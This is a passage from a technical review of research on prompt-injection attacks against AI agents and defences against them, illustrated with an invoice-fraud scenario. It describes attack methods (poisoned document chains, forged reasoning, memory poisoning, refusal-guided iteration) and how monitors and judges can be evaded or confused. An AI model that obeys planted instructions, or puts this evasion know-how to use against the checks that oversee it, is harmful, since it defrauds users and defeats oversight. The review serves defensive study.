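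To write the first document, the attacker asks the system the target question and reads the searches it makes. The rest of the chain is the same for every question. The researchers also ran a version called No-Trace, in which the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. They tested 100 questions from each of three datasets on a ReAct agent and WebThinker, an agent built for reasoning models. The figures are the shares of questions for which the answer contained the attacker's chosen text.

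| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA, No-Trace | MuSiQue, No-Trace | 2Wiki, No-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 66% | 54% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 78% | 62% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 57% | 46% | 38% | 30% | 36% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 53% | 39% | 23% | 33% | 24% |

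When the attacker couldn't see the agent's steps, average attack success against WebThinker fell from about 45% to 31%, so seeing them helped but wasn't essential. Using a chain of documents mattered more. Merging them all into one cut success on HotpotQA from 39% to 12% for the ReAct agent with Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% for WebThinker with QwQ-32B. Further searches can help an agent recover from a bad document, but an attacker can also use them to mislead it more.

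On the ReAct agent, KidnapRAG was far ahead of older attacks with three of the four models, but not with Qwen2.5-32B. With that model, an older attack that falsely presents the original task as complete succeeded 35%, 61% and 53% of the time on the three datasets, within five points of KidnapRAG on each. The paper includes this attack in its appendix but not in its main results table.

For each question, AdversarialCoT uses one document containing a false chain of reasoning for the attacker's answer. The attacker, a language model, adds the document to the collection, asks the question, and reads the response. If the system didn't retrieve the document, the attacker makes it more relevant. If the system retrieved the document but rejected its argument, the attacker looks for the evidence that persuaded the system and writes a rebuttal.

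With up to three revisions, the attack succeeded on 52–80% of questions across DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, averaging about 68%, compared with 35% for the first draft. Most of the improvement came from better arguments. The system already retrieved 73–91% of the first drafts, but those changed the answer only 23–55% of the time. After revision, retrieved drafts changed it 54–83% of the time.

Song and colleagues report that AdversarialCoT beats earlier attacks by up to 23 points, but the earlier attacks got no revisions. On a small reasoning model, AdversarialCoT's first draft succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the best earlier attack, so revising the draft using feedback explains most of the lead. The experiments also used a single round of retrieval, so they don't show how well the attack would work against an agent that can search again.

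The documents were usually less effective on other models. Averaged over the three datasets, success fell by 48% for documents refined against Qwen3, the most vulnerable of the three models, but by only 11% for those refined against GLM-4.5, the most resistant. (It is unclear whether these are percentage points.) This fits Korgul and colleagues' advice to practise on the most robust model available.

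### Attacks built from the agent's own reasoning

UDora, which uses the agent's own reasoning to search for an attack string, needs much more access, and its main experiments required the full model. They targeted ReAct agents running Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B on 100 InjecAgent cases where the plain injected instruction had failed. *UDora* reports success rates of 99% on Llama and 97% on Ministral, but these count a case as a success if any of several versions of the search worked. Neither of the two search modes alone exceeded 93% on Llama or 72% on Ministral.

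The researchers also attacked a real email agent running on GPT-4o, using only the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. The agent disclosed private emails despite an instruction not to. This shows that attackers don't always need access to the model's weights, but the case study reports no success rate. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if a service returns only text.

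JailAgent, an attack by Mao and colleagues, requires access to the agent's memory store but not to the victim's model. The attacker plants a few malicious records in the store and uses a substitute model to estimate the hidden model's probabilities. The attacker aims to make the agent take unintended actions while still giving the right final answer. On a ReAct agent using GPT-5, human judges counted the attack as successful in 66% of cases on two question sets and 33% on a third, with almost no loss of accuracy.

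Those figures are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for an outsider who can only send text, because the attacker's trained scorer also picks the agent's output from several candidates. An attacker who can do that seems to control part of the agent's software, which is more access than Mao and colleagues' threat model allows.

AdapTools comes closest to what an outside attacker could do. The attacker first practises on agents whose reasoning is visible. When an agent refuses an injected tool call, another model analyses that reasoning to identify why, and the attacker tries a new approach, up to five times. During practice, the success rate rose from about 35% after one round to more than 80% after several. The attacker then condenses what worked into a small library of strategies to reuse on other agents.

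During the attack, the attacker controls a server that the agent contacts and sees which tool the agent called last. The attacker uses records of normal tool use to predict which tool the agent would probably call next, then picks a harmful tool that resembles it. For example, during a purchase, a request to transfer money looks less suspicious than a request to delete files. Without defences, the attack succeeded 20–35% of the time on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44–69% of the time on three small open models.

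Seeing the last tool call added little. When the researchers removed the step that depends on it, the success rate fell from 26.1% to 21.4% on GPT-4.1 and from 60.6% to 52.7% on Qwen3-8B, still above the best earlier attack's 12.0% and 29.6%. Most of the gain over that attack therefore came from the practice, which needs no access to the victim.

### What limited access costs the attacker

The planted text has to reach the agent. KidnapRAG assumes that the search system indexes every poisoned document. It uses five for each expected search, and each begins with the words of that search. WebThinker's search returned five documents at a time, so the poisoned ones could have filled the entire list. On the open web, they would compete with established sites, and a search engine might rank them low or remove them. Such filtering hardly protects the invoice agent, because its job is to open the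 supplier's email.

AdversarialCoT's revisions depend on seeing which evidence influenced the model, which is harder when the provider hides the raw reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. But the No-Trace results show that an attack can work without visible reasoning, and an attacker can practise on an open model whose reasoning is visible. Hiding the reasoning probably protects much better against attacks tailored to one model than against those that exploit behaviour many models share.

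It is also unclear how well these attacks work on the strongest current models. The KidnapRAG and AdversarialCoT experiments used open models, and the commercial models in the AdapTools tests date from 2025. By June 2026, the leading closed models could mostly resist CoT Forgery. The results on GPT-6 Luna in *Climbing the Hill* are the best evidence that black-box attacks still work on newer models, but they used an attacker trained for the purpose, which a typical invoice fraudster would not have.

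Repeated attempts risk discovery, too. Sixty strange emails from one supplier would probably attract attention at a small company, but someone who can email thousands of companies needs only a low success rate. The company may also reveal more than it intends. If the invoice agent rejects an invoice and automatically emails the sender that the account number doesn't match the supplier's record, the fraudster learns which check to target next.

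## Defences that check the reasoning before the action

An input filter checks an email before the invoice agent reads it. Other defences act after the agent has read the email and decided what to do, but before the payment tool runs.

*AttriGuard* (2026) argues that a defence should wait until the agent tries to call a tool. Filters that judge a text by its contents can miss an order written as workflow notes or data, with no phrase that resembles an injection. The harm comes only when the agent calls a tool, and by then there is a specific action to judge. Whether the agent should pay this account for this employee is a more definite question than whether an email looks suspicious.

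Some of these checks use the agent's reasoning as input. When the model's provider hides the full reasoning, a company can apply these checks only to the tool call and any summary of the reasoning it receives.

### Three reflectors against the foot-in-the-door attack

Nakash and colleagues tested three reflectors against the attack that puts a harmless request before the malicious one. Self-reflection, which needed the least computation, added an instruction to the agent's own prompt to reconsider safety after each thought. The other two paused the run whenever a thought followed a tool result. The hesitation check, run by Llama-3.1-70B, tested whether the thought sounded reluctant. The safety check covered the broader question of whether it was safe and appropriate to go ahead. After an alarm, the system could warn the user, ask for confirmation or stop.

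The table gives the attack's success rate among valid runs, with a calculator request as the harmless opening.

| Model | No reflector | Self-reflection | Hesitation check | Safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 63.6% | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.9% | 89.2% | 64.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 12.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 71.8% | 74.5% | 67.4% | 8.6% |

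Self-reflection changed little and may have made the plain attack more successful. On Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered the plain attack's success rate from 70.5% to 62.8% of valid runs, but raised the share of runs that were valid from 51.2% to 83.3%. The attack therefore succeeded in about 52% of all runs, up from about 36%.

The hesitation check can catch only thoughts that express doubt, and most hijacked agents produced none. The safety check worked far better. It did about as well against data theft, where it cut the attack success rate to between 1.3% and 10.9%.

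Nakash and colleagues did not test the reflectors on thoughts they had inserted, because they assumed that a harmful thought would always set off an alarm. That assumption is reasonable when the thought is an open plan to send a stranger the administrator's password, but much less safe when it is an explanation of why an account number is acceptable.

### What false alarms cost

To measure false alarms, the researchers had GPT-4o write 1,000 harmless thoughts that a ReAct agent might have. The hesitation check flagged none of them, and the safety check flagged 16%.

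An agent has many thoughts in one task, so the errors add up. If a check wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless thoughts, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ thoughts is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.16$, the safety check would interrupt about 83% of ten-step tasks ($1 - 0.84^{10}$). The invoice agent has only two thoughts that follow a tool result and lead to another tool call, but the check would still interrupt 29% of legitimate invoices. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% for the check to interrupt fewer than 10% of ten-step tasks.

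Real alarms are probably not independent. A check that tends to flag payments would interrupt most payment tasks and few others. More tasks would then run uninterrupted than if alarms were independent, but the agent would be nearly useless for paying invoices. The hesitation check raised no alarms in 1,000 thoughts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% per thought, or 3% of ten-step tasks.

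Nakash and colleagues warn that people who get too many alarms stop looking at them carefully. If one thought in 1,000 were hijacked and the safety check caught every hijacked thought, the finance team would see about 160 false alarms for every real one.

A judge trained to check an agent's reasoning might do better. *Adversarial Reasoning Manipulation in Small Language Models* (2026) tested four small open models in a ReAct set-up, using a benchmark of 300 samples that covered direct injections, poisoned memories and manipulation spread over several turns. The attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time on average, with a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models. The study attributes the gap to the quality of each model's instruction tuning, but four models are too few to rule out other differences.

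The best of the study's four detectors, a language model fine-tuned as a judge, reached an F1 score of 0.872 and added 7.2% to the running time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught), so it doesn't show which of the two is weak. A judge that catches 77% of attacks with no false alarms would get the same score as one that catches every attack but is wrong in 23% of its alarms, though the two would affect the invoice agent very differently. Classical machine-learning classifiers came fairly close to the judge with almost no overhead.

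### Comparing the action with the user's request

A checker can test whether a thought serves the user's request, rather than whether it is safe in general. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes one such check, AlignmentCheck, which is part of Meta's open-source set of guards for agents. After each step, a separate language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier thoughts and tool calls, and its latest chosen action and the thought behind it. The model writes a short analysis and returns a verdict on whether the agent is pursuing a goal other than the user's.

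In one published example, a user asks an agent to buy Halloween items. A product search returns no products, only planted text written as if the user had switched to a request about saved apartments. The agent concludes that the user has changed the request and prepares to list the apartments. All six Llama models tested as checkers flagged this, although the smallest one misdescribed what the agent was doing. The agent's reasoning was coherent, but the checkers could compare it with the original request.

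Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, not on live agents. PromptGuard 2 in the table is Meta's input filter.

| Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck wrongly stopped about one in ten of the clean runs that would otherwise have succeeded. This is a much smaller loss than the safety reflector caused, though it depends on a capable checker (here Llama 4 Maverick). Smaller Llama models also blocked attacks but stopped far more legitimate work.

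The attack figures probably make the guards look somewhat better than they are. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if a guard raised a flag anywhere in the run, so some flags may have come after the harm. Every attack also used the same template, an "important" message that gives the agent a separate task. On Meta's own, more varied set of 300 attacked and 300 clean scenarios, AlignmentCheck caught a little over 83% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

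Task Shield works on a similar principle, but *The Task Shield* (2025) describes it as checking each instruction as well as each tool call.

### When the hijacked reasoning looks sound

AlignmentCheck works best when the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task. The checker's instructions are to pass any action related to the request and, when in doubt, to assume that the agent is on course. These rules reduce false alarms, but they can also let through fraud that is related to the task. For example, an invoice agent misled by a false rule about matching accounts is still paying the invoice it was asked to handle, so the checker would probably allow the payment.

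Better reasoning may make the problem worse. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, lists a case in its vulnerability catalogue in which a CV contains planted instructions on how a model should judge the applicant. An ordinary Qwen3 model complied by making up facts, which a reviewer could spot. The reasoning version of the same model instead built a persuasive argument, for instance that cultural fit outweighed the technical requirements the applicant did not meet. The case involved document screening rather than a tool loop, but a checker that looks for bad arguments would have found little to flag.

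The attack can also manipulate the checker. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could target the agent and the checker together. They keep tool results away from the checker and scan its input with PromptGuard 2. This helps, but the agent's thoughts often quote or paraphrase what it has just read, so planted text can still reach the checker.

Withholding tool results also limits what a checker can catch. A checker that never sees Harrow Print's supplier record can't notice that the account number there differs from the one in the payment, or tell a forged supplier lookup from a real one. Seeing the results lets it compare the numbers, but also exposes it to everything the fraudster wrote.

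### Measuring which text caused the action

Another group of defences tests whether the agent would still take an action if part of its context were missing, rather than judging the content of its reasoning. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends less on what the user asked. It therefore runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked. If the agent makes the same tool call, something else in the context probably caused it.

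Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this influence separately for each piece of text. Their defence has six steps:

1. The agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending money. Searches and other low-risk actions run without a check.
2. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, calculates how probable the proposed call is given the whole context. It repeats the calculation without the user's request, and then without each tool result in turn.
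3. The system flags any tool result that contributed more to the call than the user's request did.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites the flagged results to remove planted instructions and keep the facts. It sees the user's request and a description of the proposed tool, which helps it tell the two apart.
5. The system replaces every thought the agent has written since the first flagged result with a placeholder.
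6. The agent plans again from the cleaned context, and its new action runs without a second check.

If $Y$ is the proposed call, $C$ the full context and $X$ the part removed, the influence of $X$ is

$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens in $Y$ gives $\bar{\Delta}_X$, which makes long and short calls comparable. With $U$ for the user's request and $S$ for a tool result, the system flags $S$ when

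$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

The default is $\tau = 0$, and a higher value flags more text.

In a hypothetical example, a payment call of 20 tokens has a log probability of −4. Removing the employee's request lowers it to −6, while removing the email instead lowers it to −44. The request therefore contributes 0.1 per token and the email 2.0, so the system flags the email.

The fifth step, masking the agent's thoughts, follows from the thought-injection results. If the agent has already written that it should pay the new account, cleaning the email leaves that thought in place, and the agent may act on it again. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time without masking and 0.29% with it, averaged over all the models and attacks tested. Cleaning therefore prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and masking prevents most of the rest. If a provider hides the model's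 thoughts and requires them to be sent back unchanged, perhaps only the provider can mask them.

Kim and colleagues ran their agents on AgentDojo and on a set of 115 retail tasks from DoomArena. In the retail tasks, an attacking model followed the conversation between customer and agent and could rewrite the product catalogue as it went on. These are the results for an agent using Gemini 3 Pro:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Running time without an attack |
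|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00× |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06× |
| PiGuard, an input filter | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16× |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38× |

The filter stopped nearly as many attacks as CausalArmor but disrupted ordinary work far more, making the agent fail a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

Kim and colleagues also derive a limit on the risk. If a run has $T$ steps and $m$ harmful actions are available, the probability that the agent takes any of them is at most

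$$T \cdot m \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's preference for the right action over any harmful one once the planted text is gone, and $\gamma$ is the extra margin that cleaning provides. Both are measured in log probabilities. For ten steps and five harmful actions, $\beta + \gamma$ must be at least 8.5 to keep the risk below 1%. The formula is sound, but it assumes that cleaning leaves the harmful action without support, which is in doubt.

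Making the email more persuasive doesn't help the attacker at the measuring stage, because it also raises the email's measured influence. The model that cleans the email is a better target, since it reads the full text. It is also instructed to keep facts, and a false rule written as payment terms looks like a fact. If the rule is still there after cleaning, the agent will plan again from the same false premise.

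This method may also flag honest invoices. The email supplies the amount, so removing it makes the exact payment call much less likely even without an attack. A false alarm does less harm here than with a reflector, because the agent takes extra time to plan again instead of being stopped. MELON blocks the call when it finds a match. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *PIPETTE*, it reduced the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that a Qwen3-4B agent completed from 61.9% to 54.6%.

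Kim and colleagues acknowledge two further weak points in CausalArmor. An attacker who spreads the influence over several tool results could escape a test that removes one at a time, although the researchers think this is hard to do in natural language. An attacker who knows which small model measures the influence could also practise against it, so they advise companies to keep its identity secret or change the model regularly.

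### Correcting the model's attention

A defender who runs the model can look for signs of a hijack inside it, however its thoughts are worded. The model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ICON* that a hijacked model tends to concentrate its attention on a few planted tokens, while a model doing its normal task spreads attention over the whole run.

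For each attention head, one of many units that compute such weights in parallel, ICON calculates the entropy of the weights as the model writes its response. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight from the $i$-th new token to the $j$-th of $N$ earlier ones, the entropy is

$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

This value is near 1 when attention is spread evenly and near 0 when it falls on a single token. ICON takes the minimum, mean and standard deviation for every head in a few selected layers and passes them to a classifier with about 31,500 parameters. The researchers trained the classifier on 255 examples in under two minutes.

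When the classifier detects an attack, ICON scales down the largest attention values in the affected heads before the model normalises them. This shifts attention back to the rest of the context, so the agent can carry on with the user's task instead of being stopped.

Wang and colleagues tested ICON on ReAct agents running three small open models and compared it with Qwen3Guard, a guard model that rejects suspicious input. The figures are averages over three kinds of attack.

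| Model | Attack success: no defence | Qwen3Guard | ICON | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Qwen3Guard | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 43.1% | 43.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 20.7% | 20.9% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-8B | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 15.9% |

The abstract claims a gain of more than 50% in completed tasks, but these figures show gains over Qwen3Guard of 25%, 42% and 49%. On Qwen3-8B, repeating the user's request let the agent complete 51.0% of tasks, close to ICON's 53.8%, although 16.8% of attacks still succeeded.

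ICON also detected attacks from benchmarks it had not trained on, catching 97–98% in AgentDojo but only 80–85% in InjecAgent. After detecting an attack, it recovered the user's task in about half to two thirds of cases.

Persuasive text should be less likely to mislead this method than a judge that reads the agent's thoughts, but the method has a weakness when checking invoices. An agent copying an account number has to focus its attention on those few tokens, whether the number belongs to Harrow Print or a fraudster. Liu and colleagues' false rules also disturbed the model's attention less than ordinary goal hijacking did. ICON was tested on attacks that tried to make the agent call an unauthorised tool, so the results don't show whether it would detect a false rule.

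### Training the agent to make the check itself

He and colleagues train the agent to do the checking itself, with much better results than prompted self-reflection, which failed. Their method, PIPETTE, changes the model's weights, as StruQ and SecAlign do, but it also rewards what the model writes in its reasoning. After each tool result, the agent should look for attempts to redirect it, then check that every tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised. A tool result may supply data for that goal but may not add a new one.

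A judge model scores whether the reasoning contains both checks. A further reward applies to individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the attack, so the researchers compare how likely the model is to write a token $y$ after a note to ignore the attack ($z^+$) and after a note to obey it ($z^-$):

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid H, z^+)}{\pi(y \mid H, z^-)}$$

Here $H$ is the context up to that token, including the planted text, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. Training favours tokens with a high $r$. Scoring each token identifies which parts of the response went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole run might only teach the model to refuse.

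He and colleagues attacked the trained agents on 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, using automated searches that made up to about 250 attempts on each pair. These are the success rates for the stronger search:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Not tested | 10.0% |

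With 40 pairs, 10% is only four successful attacks, so the true rate could be above 20%. Even so, the improvement on the two larger models is too big to be due to chance. Without an attack, the trained agents completed about as many tasks as they did before training.

How much the reasoning checks contribute is less clear. On Qwen3-4B, training the agent only on whether each run ended well cut the success rate of one unseen attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. The full method, which adds both reasoning checks and token rewards, cut it to 1.4%. These additions seem to have helped more with ordinary work, raising the completion rate on clean tasks from 59.8% to 65.0%.

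*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) also trains on the reasoning, rewarding a model under attack for reasoning much as it would from clean evidence. Its main results come from school maths questions, not live tool loops. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training cut the attack's success rate from 65.5% to 6.1% when the planted text appeared in retrieved documents. The same attack worked 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved text, so a defence tested only in chat may look much better than it is.

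A check trained into the agent has the same trouble with plausible falsehoods as a separate one. PIPETTE's rule allows a tool result to supply data, so it allows a fraudulent account number. The agent also has no independent view of the evidence, because the model checking the email is the same one the attacker is trying to mislead.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence being tested, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. Zhan and colleagues broke the defences they tested by adapting attacks to them. One of those defences was an instruction to a ReAct agent, in capital letters, not to carry out commands from its observations.

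Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, as He and colleagues point out. The attacker may know how the defence works, or may keep trying and learn from each attempt. PIPETTE's attackers were adaptive in the second sense. They saw the result of each attempt, but had no instructions specific to PIPETTE and relied on small models. The attacker in CausalArmor's retail test adjusted to the conversation, which is not the same as designing an attack around CausalArmor.

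The strongest attacks in ICON adapted to the agent's current task. But *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) notes that ICON and several similar methods report no tests in a tool loop against an attacker who knows the defence.

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, has undergone harder tests. It subtracts a fixed direction from the model's internal state at every token of every tool result, so that the model treats planted text less like an instruction. It has no detector for an attacker to fool. On the two models tested most thoroughly, it cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% and from 73% to 18.8%. Against the same attacker, the best filter that left ordinary work intact was hardly better than no defence. Attackers who had the exact direction and full access to the model succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases.

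Role probes, which read a model's internal signal for a text's role, seem well suited to detecting forged reasoning, but a detector built on that signal could work on one model and fail on another. Russinovich found that the signal helped cause one model to follow injections but had no such link in a second model.

CounterSteer was much weaker when the attacker changed only an input to the tool, such as an account number, and not the choice of tool. Russinovich found no sign of the decision to use the attacker's value in the model's activations, either while it read the planted text or at the other points examined before it began to write the input. The decision became readable only as the model wrote the value, and steering the model at that stage did not remove it. Russinovich concludes that an agent also needs controls on where each input comes from.

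## Defences that replace the agent's own confidence with outside evidence

A fraudster can write an account number into an email, but usually can't write one into the company's supplier record. It is therefore safer for a payment to depend on the record than on the agent's confidence after reading the email. Decisions to allow other actions that could cause harm should likewise depend on evidence that planted text can't change.

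Most agents don't work this way. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, point out that an agent usually keeps the same permissions throughout a run, even after reading text that nobody should trust. They would let an action through only if

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta$$

where $T_B$ is trust in the agent's information, $T_I$ is trust in its plan, $R_P$ is the harm the action could do, and $\theta$ is a threshold, typically above 1. The rule is only as good as the trust figures, though. If they come from the agent itself, an attacker who can influence its confidence can also influence its permissions.

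### A second model that scores each tool call

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) calculates a confidence score from a second model's token probabilities, because the services that run the strongest agents often hide those agents' token probabilities. The second model is a small open model, such as Qwen3-32B, and it receives the agent's context, the tool descriptions and the call the agent proposes.

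There are four such scores. AUC again measures how well a score separates correct tool calls from incorrect ones. Each row comes from a different benchmark, so the rows can't be used to rank the scores.

| Score | What it measures | Mistake it suits | AUC | AUC of the agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Probability of "yes" when asked if the call is correct | A call or program that is wrong as a whole | 0.894 | 0.788 |
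| Teacher forcing | Probability of the exact values in the call | A wrong value | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises that probability | A value the request doesn't support | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| Tool-choice competition | Whether the scorer prefers the chosen tool to similar ones | The wrong tool | 0.681 | 0.624 |

Request-PMI uses the same subtraction as CausalArmor.

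A company rarely knows in advance which kind of mistake to expect, so Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging the scores. Across six tests, the average of the verdict and teacher forcing was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while one of them alone fell as much as 0.180 below it. A score can also be higher for mistakes than for correct calls. For example, teacher forcing may favour the usual value for an input even when that value is wrong for the request. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to use labelled examples to determine whether a high value of each score indicated a correct call or a mistake.

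The verdict's advantage over the agent's stated confidence varies a lot. On hard programming problems, with a large model doing the scoring, the verdict reached an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for stated confidence. With a small scorer, the advantage across five datasets was 0.022. Asking the agent several times and checking whether its answers agree, as an early ReAct variant did, worked poorly on two closed models because they repeated the same call 94–96% of the time.

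Zhao and colleagues tested a gate that accepted only the highest-scoring half of the calls, which raised accuracy among the accepted calls by 5 to 16 points, depending on the benchmark. They also gave the agent the score with each tool result and let it decide what to do. Task success rose from 0.399 to 0.518 on NL2BASH, a set of command-line tasks, and from 0.595 to 0.731 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps.

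The AppWorld gain doesn't seem to come from the information in the score, because random numbers raised success almost as much, to 0.727. On NL2BASH, random numbers raised it only to 0.440. According to the researchers, the results differ because mistakes on AppWorld mostly produce error messages that already show the agent what went wrong, while about half of wrong steps on NL2BASH return plausible output. A fraudulent payment is more like those NL2BASH steps, since the bank confirms it like any other payment.

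None of these tests involved an attacker. In the closest one, the researchers corrupted one call in each run, and the gate raised accuracy substantially, from 54% to 84% on one benchmark. But the rest of the context was unaltered, so the bad call stood out. An injection changes the context before the agent makes the bad call, so the call fits the context.

The scorer would read the same email as the invoice agent, including any false rule about matching accounts. Teacher forcing might rate the fraudster's account number as likely simply because the scorer can copy it from the email. Request-PMI would help little, because the employee's request names Harrow Print but no account. Zhao and colleagues make no claim for cases where the deciding fact is missing from the context, as when an email says a supplier has changed banks.

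Two of their design choices are also better suited to catching mistakes than to preventing fraud. The scorer can run at the same time as the tool, and if scoring takes too long, the call goes ahead without a score. A payment gate would have to wait for the score and block the payment if none arrived.

### Which scores can run a gate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight confidence scores by how many answers a gate could accept while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate. They tested one small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 10,705 single-turn questions, nearly all of which asked for a phrase from a supplied passage. The model answered 81% correctly.

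The best score came from a probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's final hidden state after the model has written its answer. Three text-only predictors received only the passage, question and answer, which may be all that a company using a closed model has. Laya is an open model that returns a probability without writing text, similar to the fast decision models that false comments misled in *Too Fast to Doubt?*.

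| Score | AUC | Calibration error | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy | The same on six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only predictors | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 9.0–22.7% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Model judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Self-score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

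The scores with the lowest calibration error were the worst gates. A score of 81% for every answer would have no calibration error at all, and would be useless for choosing which answers to accept. The self-score came close to this, with only eight distinct values across all the answers. A gate needs resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. In the notation used earlier for calibration error, with $\overline{\text{acc}}$ for overall accuracy,

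$$\text{resolution} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \overline{\text{acc}}\bigr)^2$$

The probe's resolution was 0.064, compared with 0.012 for the self-score. Rescaling a score can fix its calibration but can't improve its ranking of the answers.

The low figures for the judge and the self-score are weak evidence about stronger models, because both came from the same 2-billion-parameter model. The probe transferred only partly to the unfamiliar datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the answers it accepted fell from 95% to 88%.

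This study had no attacker either, and all of its scores depend on text that an attacker could have written. The probe uses the internal state of a model that has already processed the passage, and the text-only predictors receive the passage itself. Also, for most of these questions, an answer counts as right if it matches the passage, so a model that accurately copies a false account number from an email has given the kind of answer the probe was trained to score highly.

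### A judge that can object only when it is confident

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines fixed rules with a model judge. The rules check each action first. If they are inconclusive, the judge evaluates the action in context and returns a verdict with a confidence level. The judge's objection overrides the rules' verdict only if that confidence reaches a threshold.

The threshold has to differ between model families because some judges flag actions much more readily than others. On 630 test actions, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 19.7% of safe actions and let through 1.7% of dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 1.6% and let through 9.9%. The GPT judge needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down, while the Claude judges can use a looser one. Yang set the thresholds by hand for each provider. A company that changed its judge but kept the old threshold could get far more false alarms or miss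 more attacks.

With the gate, the best combination was 98.3% accurate on those actions, compared with 95.4% for the rules alone. It let through 0.9% of dangerous actions, down from 6.1%, without increasing false alarms. On 189 less familiar actions, the rules alone were right only 48.1% of the time, and the best judge did better without them, at 85.2%.

The test actions were curated examples, many of them dangerous, but the tests included no attacker who adapted to the system. Yang assumes that an attacker may control the content of an action, which the judge has to read. The gate leaves a permissive verdict in place when confidence is low, the opposite of a gate that lets confident payments through. The attacker therefore only has to make the judge unsure, and researchers have better evidence that attacks can lower a model's stated confidence than that they can raise it.

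Yang gives an example that no judge could decide from the action alone. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief can use the same command to read a stored password. A payment to the fraudster likewise looks just like a payment to Harrow Print unless the judge knows who owns the account.

### Checking inputs against a record

A record check compares the inputs to a tool call with data that outsiders can't edit. It needs no confidence score, and ordinary code can make the comparison, so the wording of an email has no effect on the result.

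*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds its record from earlier runs without attacks. It stores each combination of tool, argument and value, then looks up the recipients, accounts and product identifiers in new calls. It leaves out message texts and web addresses because they change every time. The record wouldn't include a new supplier or an honest supplier's new account.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) builds its list during the run. It accepts an action's target if the user named it or if it appeared in the proper field of a trusted tool's result. For example, it would accept an account number from the account field of the supplier record but not one from the body of an email. Actions that change something can't add values to the list, and neither can a lookup whose inputs came from untrusted text. For the same task, tool history and call, the decision doesn't depend on which model runs the agent.

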